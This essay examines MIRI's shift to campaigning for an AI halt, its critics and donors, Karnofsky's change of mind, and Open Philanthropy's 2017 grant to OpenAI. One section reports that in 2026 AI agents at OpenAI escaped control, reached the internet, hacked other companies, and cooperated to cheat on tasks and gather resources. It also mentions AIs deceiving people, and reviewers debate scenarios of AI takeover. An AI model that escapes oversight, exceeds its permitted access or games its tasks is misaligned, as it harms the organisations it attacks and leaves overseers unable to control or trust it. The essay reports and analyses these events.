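Harsher critics said MIRI would discourage the people who might have solved the problem. One LessWrong commenter wrote that MIRI had severely demoralized many motivated young people by "giving up", and that convincing someone a route is closed is an excellent way to stop them from taking it. Another critic, on the EA Forum, predicted that MIRI would probably fail at politics but succeed at dissuading people from technical work. A reader who had himself found the decision demoralizing replied that an organization should do what it thinks will work, rather than continue with something it thinks is hopeless to trick others into trying.

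That reply is right about honesty, but it doesn't answer the critics' point that MIRI might be wrong about the technical prospects. There is also little evidence that the announcement drove many people out of the field, since technical safety work alone employed more people in 2025 than the whole field had in 2022. It may have led fewer people to try the kind of theory that MIRI gave up, where its opinion had the most influence.

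The most developed objection on LessWrong concerned that kind of theory. The commenter guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever attacked the alignment problem directly with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they supposed light to travel. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity but never took the final step. On this account, progress can look impossible to everyone in a field because they all have the same wrong concepts. The commenter wanted more people to try unrelated approaches, and worried that MIRI was treating the failure of its own approach as a sign that nobody could succeed. The comparison does identify a gap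 in MIRI's reasoning, since Soares had admitted in 2020 that he did not know why the research had failed, but it can't show that anyone will find the right concepts for alignment.

Another commenter, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, had at first thought it overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment and now thought it overconfident about how hard alignment was. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half and considered that more than enough to justify a pause, so he thought MIRI could make its case without claiming near certainty. He also warned that if MIRI campaigned on a large scale and turned out to be wrong, it would discredit everyone else who had called for a pause. Someone at MIRI replied that its spokesmen stressed that alignment was unsolved, without going into how hard Yudkowsky thought it was. The title of the book, twenty months later,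 made this defence harder to use.

One EA Forum commenter questioned MIRI's honesty. He welcomed the new strategy as merely pessimistic, in contrast to what he called the deceptive resignation of "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky's 2022 April Fools' essay. The comment had a clearly negative score. A few days later he apologized for its nastiness but left it up because more voters had marked agreement than disagreement. He inferred that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them.

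Bourgon answered that this did not match his experience. In his conversations, people usually thought MIRI candid whether or not they liked it. He added that the 2022 essay had been needlessly confusing, which is different from being dishonest. Neither man had good evidence, since the votes came from whoever happened to read a sarcastic comment, and some voters may have been agreeing only that the new strategy was better. People also seldom tell a chief executive that they think his organization lies. Bourgon's concession about the essay is the most useful part of the exchange, because it shows how a badly judged joke had turned into a question about integrity almost two years later. The essay still came up in December 2025, when Kraus (2025) began *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his review of the book for the legal publication Lawfare, by discussing it.

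### What the donors did

MIRI did not ask the public for money until almost two years after the announcement. Duleba had promised a fundraiser for 2024, but MIRI was still funded by large gifts from 2020 and 2021 and had spent less while it reconsidered its strategy (MIRI, 2024). When it opened its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, it said it did not know how many past funders would also pay for communication and governance.

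MIRI sought $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported MIRI's earlier research, offered to match the first $1.6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $1.80 million. This secured the full match and brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026.

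| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors, December 2025 | $1.80 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching grant | $1.60 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million | 61% |

Missing the target is weak evidence that donors disliked the new strategy. MIRI based the target on its own needs, not on an estimate of what donors would give. It wanted two years' spending in reserve, or $16 million, and expected to have $10 million, so it set out to raise the difference. Cryptocurrency markets were also down for much of the last quarter of 2025, and MIRI has received a lot from people with crypto fortunes in good years.

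About 350 people donated in 2025, almost the same number as in the 2018 fundraiser, which had 345 donors. Of the 2025 donors, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave the other 38%, an average of about $3,500 each. Many old supporters were therefore willing to give substantial sums for work very different from what they had originally funded.

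Yet even if all 155 had also given in 2018, more than half of that year's donors did not give in 2025. (The figures are slightly rough, because MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one.) Some may have left because of the change, and others may have lost interest or run short of money at any time in those seven years. MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, so there is no way to see when they left. The new donors' reasons are just as unclear. They may have given because MIRI had changed, because they had read the book, or because AI frightened them and they already knew of MIRI.

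The match probably affected the total as well. About 71% of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, and MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed to collect the full grant. Late cheques and other adjustments later raised the total to $1.80 million. Donors who gave in the last week may have liked the strategy, but they also knew that MIRI would lose any part of the grant that donations didn't match.

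Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors together. MIRI thanked him in its announcement but didn't say why he gave. By 2026 anyone who funded MIRI was mostly funding a campaign for a halt, so his gift shows that he was willing to fund such a campaign. It doesn't show that the new strategy persuaded him to support MIRI, since Open Philanthropy had been MIRI's largest funder when MIRI did alignment research. MIRI named Moskovitz himself as the donor, so the gift is not evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought.

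Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who answered questions under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the EA Forum, wrote that MIRI was asking only people who would fund a range of unusual experiments, many of which would come to nothing. He said donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. He was describing how MIRI had always worked, so donors who stayed away for this reason were not judging its turn to policy.

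### Had the argument changed too?

Reviewers in the press disagreed sharply about the book. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that it was not the masterpiece that might jolt everyone awake. The criticism most relevant to MIRI's change of strategy came from Clara Collier, who is closer to the field and says she worries about superintelligent AI herself. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she complained that MIRI had lived through a revolution in AI without changing its conclusions.

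Collier wrote that, between about 2005 and 2008, Yudkowsky imagined AI systems that programmers would write by hand. One of them would learn to improve itself, grow rapidly more intelligent, and end up with values nobody had intended. Modern systems are neural networks, whose abilities emerge from training on enormous amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky was sceptical of such networks for years, and has admitted that this was a mistake. Yet in Collier's words, "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". The book gives a reason to expect alien values, which is that companies grow AIs without designing them, but Yudkowsky already expected alien values when he thought people would design them. She wrote that the book uses facts when they support its argument and falls back on pure reason when they don't.

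Much of this is compatible with what MIRI said in 2024. Bourgon never claimed that MIRI had rethought why superintelligence is dangerous, only what to do about it. Still, Collier's criticism limits the praise for humility. MIRI made real admissions, that its research had failed and that it had misjudged the public, but neither concerned the belief on which the organization rests.

Sabien argued that this belief had never depended on the type of AI. Yudkowsky, he said, thought alignment would be very hard even for a machine built from parts people understood, and harder still for one grown through training. Sabien compared the problem to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. By this analogy, Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about neural networks were about the steps along the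 way and did not undermine his prediction of the outcome.

This is a coherent answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the comparison assumes a lot. People know Stockfish will win because it was built only to win and has played a vast number of games under fixed rules. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity, and the dispute is partly about whether it would want to. Another commenter in the thread raised the related objection that Sabien kept defending the claim that powerful AI would be hard to make safe, while the book makes the much narrower claim that it would kill everyone.

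Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to the review at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier had treated a sudden, self-driven explosion of intelligence as essential to MIRI's case. Harms answered that the book's story of an AI takeover leaves out such an explosion until after humanity has lost control, because the authors wanted to show that their argument didn't depend on it. Collier had also argued that if AI improves gradually, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Harms compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late, where engineers can use everything they have learned about spacecraft but get only one attempt. He argued that experience with weaker AIs would help, but wouldn't give anyone practice on an AI that could take over the world.

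Collier conceded in the comments that she had worded her point about the intelligence explosion too strongly. She maintained her main point, that the book's argument needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. Without that break, what people learn from the earlier systems might be enough. She also doubted that there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, since that depends on such things as slow laboratory experiments and how people respond. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but the authors had set out, as their title says, to show that everyone will.

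Harms agreed with her on that last point. He wrote that the book does not establish that extinction is certain, and that he would raise an eyebrow at a reader who became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading it. This is a significant concession for MIRI's public campaign. MIRI can still defend its policy, because a large chance of extinction might justify a halt as well as a certainty would. The concession is more damaging to its rhetoric, since Duleba had promised the plain truth as MIRI saw it, and a MIRI researcher was now saying that the institute's most prominent statement of its case claims more than it proves.

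The disagreement also affects which policies make sense. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier thought this rule would be impossible to implement, would ruin the global economy, and could be justified only by MIRI's very specific beliefs about how AI will develop. Harms replied that eight of these chips cost over $200,000, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary people, who could keep using the AI they already had. Harms seems to have the stronger economic argument about the monitoring itself. Giving up future AI systems would be a much greater loss, and whether it is justified depends on the probabilities they were arguing about.

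In 2024, MIRI's critics on LessWrong asked for predictions that could be checked before the end of the world. A defender of MIRI replied that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another reader pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they refused to. Sabien later claimed that some of MIRI's intermediate predictions had come true, including that AIs would deceive people and develop drives nobody had given them.

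Events in 2026 strengthened his case. In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose that May, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. The agents cooperated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. Collier had written in 2025 that the motives of misbehaving AIs had so far been easy enough to understand, and that existing methods handled the problem reasonably well. Her second claim now looks too optimistic. But the agents did not take over the world, and people discovered and investigated them. This is roughly the kind of warning that Collier and other believers in gradual progress had expected.

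## Why did Open Philanthropy's founders change their minds about AI risk?

Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy when it became MIRI's largest funder, but in 2012 he had told donors that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, would probably do better without their money. He was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and he made the case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong because he expected the institute's supporters to see it there.

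He had objected to the institute's plan and questioned its competence, but he had never dismissed the danger. He had written for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject.

### The 2012 criticism

The institute wanted to solve the Friendly AI problem before anyone built AGI. Karnofsky objected that this left no room for trial and error. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched on an AI it had argued was safe, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument. He reasoned that a small error anywhere could be fatal, and that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages.

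Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only shows the result to a person. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver into following it would serve. He believed that almost all software worked this way and that advanced AI probably could too. People could then use a powerful tool to study agents safely. He thought the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging researchers to build Friendly agents.

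His third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organization. He thought it had few impressive endorsements, passed up chances to test its abilities, and seemed to believe without much evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009, someone stole $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's own leaders did too.

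### How the institute answered

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director for the past six months, read a draft. He replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones the institute had never clearly answered. In the comments he listed recent improvements, including a donor database, a strategic plan and regular checks on the bank accounts. Yudkowsky said these changes had required more money, but Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that many were cheap and came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit.

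The theft also came up in the comments under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012). One reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser wrote that he knew of a charity that had lost more to a thief and told nobody, because donors would have punished it for the loss and given it no credit for the disclosure. He feared the institute would be treated the same way. Yudkowsky added that the board had expected this and reported the theft anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty. The student's complaint was about the missing audit, so it doesn't show that donors punish honesty, but he would not have known to ask if the institute had kept quiet.

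Yudkowsky responded to the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of detailed and well-meant criticism, then argued that a tool would need much the same safety work as an agent. If it recommended a plan too complicated for people to check, they would have to take the plan on trust. Asking only for accurate predictions would not help, because a prediction can change what people do. For example, a machine asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease might tell the patient that death was certain. If the patient then killed himself in despair, the disease would be gone at no cost.

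He also disputed that tools were the natural form of software, since cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without human approval. Leading AI researchers had not settled on tools as the obvious answer to the safety problem either. Many had their own favorite solutions, and almost none favored tools.

### What had changed by 2016

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from being sceptical of funding work on AI risk to advocating it. The other two issues were the effective altruism community and the kinds of ideas worth supporting. He published a much longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, alongside it.

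His old view of AI risk had depended heavily on what experts thought. He assumed that any question this important would have a community of qualified people studying it. Hardly any of them endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he presumed they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess at those objections was the distinction between tools and agents.

This began to look wrong after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no particular rebuttal and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. The biggest change came with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made MIRI's case more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a lot of praise,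 and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, agreed that alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his argument about tools.

Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist. He now thought that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. It made agents look easier to build than tools.

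He concluded that he had misread the experts' silence. In future he would be more hesitant to treat a lack of endorsements as evidence against an argument, and quicker to investigate ideas that sounded "wacky" but could be very important.

Karnofsky had also changed his opinion of the people making these arguments. He used to see them as overambitious, with few accomplishments and a habit of drawing strange conclusions from simple logic, and he suspected that his liking for their style of argument was a weakness. By 2016 he thought the community was the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. He particularly admired the reasoning of Carl Shulman, who had helped Yudkowsky write the reply about tools. He also came to think that MIRI's leaders saw a real chance of their scenarios happening, and were not basing their case on tiny chances of enormous stakes. He linked to a conversation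 that had helped persuade him, apparently the one recorded in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014).

Karnofsky's third change of mind was about feedback. He had believed that good ideas come almost entirely from trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. When he read about the history of philanthropy and science, he found more people than he expected who had succeeded mainly by reasoning. He tried to allow for the fact that successes are more likely to be recorded, but he admitted that he had not kept good records of what he read, which makes this the hardest part of his account to check.

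Karnofsky admitted that he had been wrong, but not that he had been at fault. He asked whether he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or had held his views out of stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people, and answered that it didn't feel that way. The record contradicts him on one point. Yudkowsky had told him in 2012 that leading AI researchers did not share his enthusiasm for tool AI, which should already have made him doubt that it was the experts' unstated objection. He seems to have given this much more weight once he noticed it himself.

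### Grants to an organization he still doubted

The change soon affected Open Philanthropy's priorities and grants. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made AI risk a major priority and called it a bigger "bet" that year than any other cause, though not necessarily in dollars. On the day Karnofsky published his September essay, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest MIRI had ever received.

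Open Philanthropy explained at length why it had not given MIRI more money. It had asked for five of MIRI's best recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

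Most of the reviewers found MIRI's work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a clever graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For these reasons, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

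Open Philanthropy gave the smaller sum partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the four advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, to support an unusual point of view, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, which may have been true but left a funder with very little basis for judging its work.

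A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very highly of it. The outside reviewers in 2016 had not seen this result because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The second reason was that Open Philanthropy had since made other grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

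One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence, particularly when the funder could not find another like him. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It argued that MIRI's research now had a better-supported chance of being extremely valuable, and one strong opinion from a good judge can reasonably raise that chance. But the grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on the new programme it began that year, which the review did not cover and which later largely failed.

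### Learning, or fitting in?

Karnofsky's 2012 critique was more popular than his 2016 essay about changing his mind. The critique has 329 points on LessWrong, while the EA Forum copy of the essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, has 19. The comparison is rough because the sites had different readers and the essay first appeared on Open Philanthropy's own blog. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the philanthropy press, gave a simpler account of the change than he had. It partly credited the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Puerto Rico conference, with winning him over.

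People who already worried about AI were pleased that Karnofsky had changed his mind, though some were still unhappy with him. After Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, one LessWrong commenter caricatured the community as cheering that the funder was "finally" taking AI seriously, then booing because the money had not gone to MIRI. If the caricature was roughly accurate, many readers were judging Karnofsky by who got the money and gave him little credit for explaining himself.

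Karnofsky expected some readers to suspect that his new friends had persuaded him, but he wrote that his social circle had played a "relatively minor" part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had much closer ties to the community. Karnofsky had learned some people's views through Beckstead. He said he had plenty of professional contact with the rest of the community but little social contact.

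This was an unusually frank disclosure, but Karnofsky was badly placed to judge how much his friends had influenced him. Besides being a housemate, Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy, where he investigated both grants to MIRI and led funding of the effective altruism community. Dewey had been a research associate of MIRI's before he joined. Some of Karnofsky's evidence also came from friends in machine learning, who told him what their colleagues thought. They may have been right, but a survey by someone outside his circle would have been a better test.

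One way to tell whether someone changed their mind because of evidence or social influence is to compare what persuaded them with what they had earlier said would. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he might change his mind if MIRI answered his objections, won better endorsements or achieved more. Some of that happened. Russell endorsed the central concern, though not MIRI itself, and Karnofsky thought MIRI had become better run. But he also decided that expert endorsements mattered less than he had thought, which made the case easier to accept. He may have been right to lower the standard, but he would probably have done the same if he had been absorbing his friends' assumptions.

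His three changes of mind were also connected. As he trusted the community more, he took its arguments about AI more seriously, and coming to believe those arguments increased his trust. He later found that Open Philanthropy's own research supported other causes popular with effective altruists, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. He took this as evidence of their good judgement, though a suspicious reader could see it as further evidence of their influence.

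The 2016 grant is the best evidence that he had not simply adopted his friends' opinions. He had come to like and respect MIRI's staff, yet Open Philanthropy paid for outside reviews, published their unflattering conclusions and gave a third of the annual sum it had considered. Other friends may still have influenced him. Amodei had commented on a draft of the 2012 essay and was now one of the advisers who doubted MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy believed that safety research works best close to the most advanced AI research, partly because of its advisers' intuitions. That belief would have suited people who worked at AI companies.

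All of this concerns Karnofsky, and his essay doesn't explain how Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money it was, came to support the new priority. At an event recorded by GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky said that he and Tuna gave final approval to grants, and that about half of each programme officer's spending was supposed to go to grants they both found convincing. Tuna had also commented on his 2012 draft, so she knew the case against MIRI.

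Karnofsky's worry in 2016 that agents might be easier to build than tools has held up better than his confidence in tools in 2012. In 2023 an EA Forum commenter was tempted to call the old argument about tools a draw, because chatbots could do far more than Karnofsky's side had expected but behaved very little like agents. Companies have since used the same kind of model to build agents, including the ones that broke loose at OpenAI in 2026.

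## Did Open Philanthropy come to regret its grant to OpenAI?

In March 2017, six months after Karnofsky explained why he had changed his mind about AI risk, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million. Some people who fear advanced AI now think this was a terrible mistake and want Open Philanthropy to admit it. It doesn't seem to have done so. Moskovitz and Karnofsky have each defended the grant with reservations. Alexander Berger, who runs the organization today, has praised its early AI grants without mentioning this one.

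### The deal

OpenAI was then a nonprofit, little more than a year old, that worked mostly on making AI more capable. According to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, the grant was $10 million a year for three years, as general support. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from having a say in how OpenAI handled safety.

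This reasoning makes the grant hard to judge afterwards. Anyone can see what OpenAI went on to build, but board meetings are private, and outsiders rarely hear when a director talks a company out of something dangerous.

Open Philanthropy mentioned some doubts about OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It thought wide distribution might reduce the risks or increase them, for instance if institutions had to keep a breakthrough secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view and knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it expected that new ones might arise. An EA Forum reader later complained that the explanation left out the biggest danger, that the grant might help bring dangerous AI sooner.

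Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised it, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was honest and let readers give the decision less weight. But it did little to make the decision more independent, because Karnofsky shared the final say on grants with Tuna and was taking the board seat himself.

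### What did OpenAI get?

Criticism began within weeks. Some people thought the board seat was a bargain, because the grant was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion endowment OpenAI eventually expected. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that if OpenAI was willing to give up a seat for so little money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* he called it the largest grant the funder had ever made.

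His argument made the grant unattractive whether or not $30 million was a lot to OpenAI. If it was, the grant would speed up an organization that did capabilities work. If it was not, the grant's value to OpenAI came from Open Philanthropy's reputation.

A commenter who disclosed a friendship with the main person linking the two organizations replied that OpenAI had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. Another commenter could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was worried about people deciding a year later how to help with AI safety, who would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

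He seems to have been at least partly right. In 2024 a critic on LessWrong wrote that, judging by conferences and job boards, the relationship had led people to work at OpenAI. A defender of the grant thought it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. Even this defender believed that the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI had mattered much more than the money, and guessed that they had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but added that most of them would have worked there without the grant.

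Hoffman also suspected that OpenAI's existence would make it harder for long-term safety organizations to raise money, a forecast that has proved less accurate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The success of companies like OpenAI is one reason donors now take AI safety seriously.

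Some readers defended the grant in 2017 by suggesting reasons that Open Philanthropy had not given, such as a confidential project inside OpenAI. Hoffman pointed out that if these were the real reasons, the published explanation was misleading. The defenders meant to be charitable, but their explanations made Open Philanthropy look more competent by making it look less honest. Years later, a LessWrong user recalled being new to the field at the time and not objecting to such things, having assumed that more experienced people had subtle reasons they would not share with a newcomer.

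### The board seat

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs what happened to the seat from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky kept it until autumn 2021, about a year and a half after the three-year grant ended. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping her brother start Anthropic, which would compete with OpenAI. In 2017 people had worried that Karnofsky's ties would make him too kind to OpenAI, but by 2021 the same ties connected him to a rival. There was no press release, and EA Forum users worked out that he had left when his name disappeared from OpenAI's website.

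Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take his place. A reader objected that Open Philanthropy's agreement had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated her but could not appoint her.

On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner resigned. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune the following May that she had accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. By then Altman had rejoined the board and three new directors had joined. EA Forum users could see no significant connection between the new directors and effective altruism, and any influence the grant had bought through the board was gone.

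### What the people responsible have said

Karnofsky gave his fullest known answer in *Holden Karnofsky*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2023. Asked about grants that might do harm, he said he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question "highly debatable". He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he credited OpenAI with some good precedents, and guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from the company's record, because much of the point had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he thought that had been beneficial.

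This is a qualified defence, though it is hard to tell how qualified because the transcript garbles his summary sentence. In the transcript, he denies that the grant was among Open Philanthropy's better ones, then adds "not one of the worse ones". He was praising the grant if the first negative is a transcription error, but close to expressing regret if the second is. One EA Forum reader took the whole answer to mean that he was very uncertain.

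Karnofsky almost certainly gave this interview before FTX collapsed in November 2022, because elsewhere in it he mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, as a billionaire trying to do as much good as possible. That was also before ChatGPT set off a race between companies, and a year before the board lost its fight with Altman, so he may think differently now. He has since gone to work for Anthropic, and if he did criticize the grant, some people would suspect him of trying to discredit a competitor.

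Karnofsky also told Patel that a funder should do its homework, look hard for possible harms, and go ahead if the benefits still seem larger, knowing that some grants will have effects nobody intended. He considered it irresponsible to act on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong. By this standard, even a grant with a disastrous outcome would not necessarily be a mistake he had to regret.

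Probably in early 2023, someone on the EA Forum asked how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board, and Moskovitz joined the discussion. He was not sure what anyone could legally share, and wrote that it is always hard to show what difference one director makes. In general, he said, Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. This is a modest description of the main benefit of a $30 million grant. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This evidence is weaker because it is secondhand and impossible to check.

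Confidentiality may explain why nobody has described what Karnofsky achieved, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of a verdict on the grant. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, so he could presumably have called the grant a mistake without revealing what happened in the boardroom.

In a later forum comment about why communities fail to prevent scandals, Moskovitz wrote that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a smoking gun, as people had just seen with Altman in the board crisis. He did not connect the crisis to the grant.

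Berger has written or spoken about Open Philanthropy's record at least three times since then without mentioning the grant. When Karnofsky left in April 2024, Berger listed Karnofsky's biggest contributions in Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. One was changing his mind and moving the organization towards catastrophic risks. The list leaves out the grant and Karnofsky's four and a half years on OpenAI's board, although a farewell is an odd place to bring up a disputed decision.

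The omission is more telling in Berger's letter of March 2026, which reviews a decade of grantmaking under the heading "Early bets compound" without saying that the funder's biggest early bet on AI went to OpenAI. His example from AI safety is a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to what became MATS, a training programme that now takes about a hundred people at a time. He does admit that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much better predictions than he had, and that the technical safety team had got off to a slow start.

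Berger's remark in September 2026 that the early bets had "aged really well" was also about AI safety funding in general. The example in Smith's article is Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI called in after its agents hacked another company that July. Berger added of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He wasn't commenting on the 2017 grant, but this view fits better with paying for outside experts than with paying for a board seat.

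Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a formal retrospective on the grant, under either of its names. It raised expectations that it might in *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, which hopes that philanthropists will increasingly share their "research, reasoning, results and mistakes", while accepting that complete transparency has drawbacks. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning about OpenAI in detail, but not an account of the results.

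Coefficient Giving may have stayed silent on this subject for several reasons besides embarrassment. Berger told Smith that his organization tries to share notes with the new OpenAI Foundation, which works on many of the same problems and has hired one of his colleagues. He also had to deny that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". A public apology for having funded OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, could have made that denial less convincing.

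### Did the money make a difference?

Moskovitz thought many critics assumed the grant had helped create OpenAI. After going back over messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its first donors might have promised more. He even hoped the grant had slowed things down.

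A critic replied that almost everyone was imagining an OpenAI with less money, or one that had to accept worse terms from someone else, rather than a world without OpenAI. The critic suspected that OpenAI's other options had been less attractive, because a board seat is a lot to give up. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to large early investors, and that Altman's attitude had been that he would love to have Open Philanthropy's support, "no worries if not". Moskovitz's account is firsthand, but he was the donor, and a good fundraiser might sound relaxed even when he needed the money.

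Another critic argued that money pays for experiments, and that their results depend partly on luck. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI might have run out of money before it had results good enough to attract that kind of investment. The critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model.

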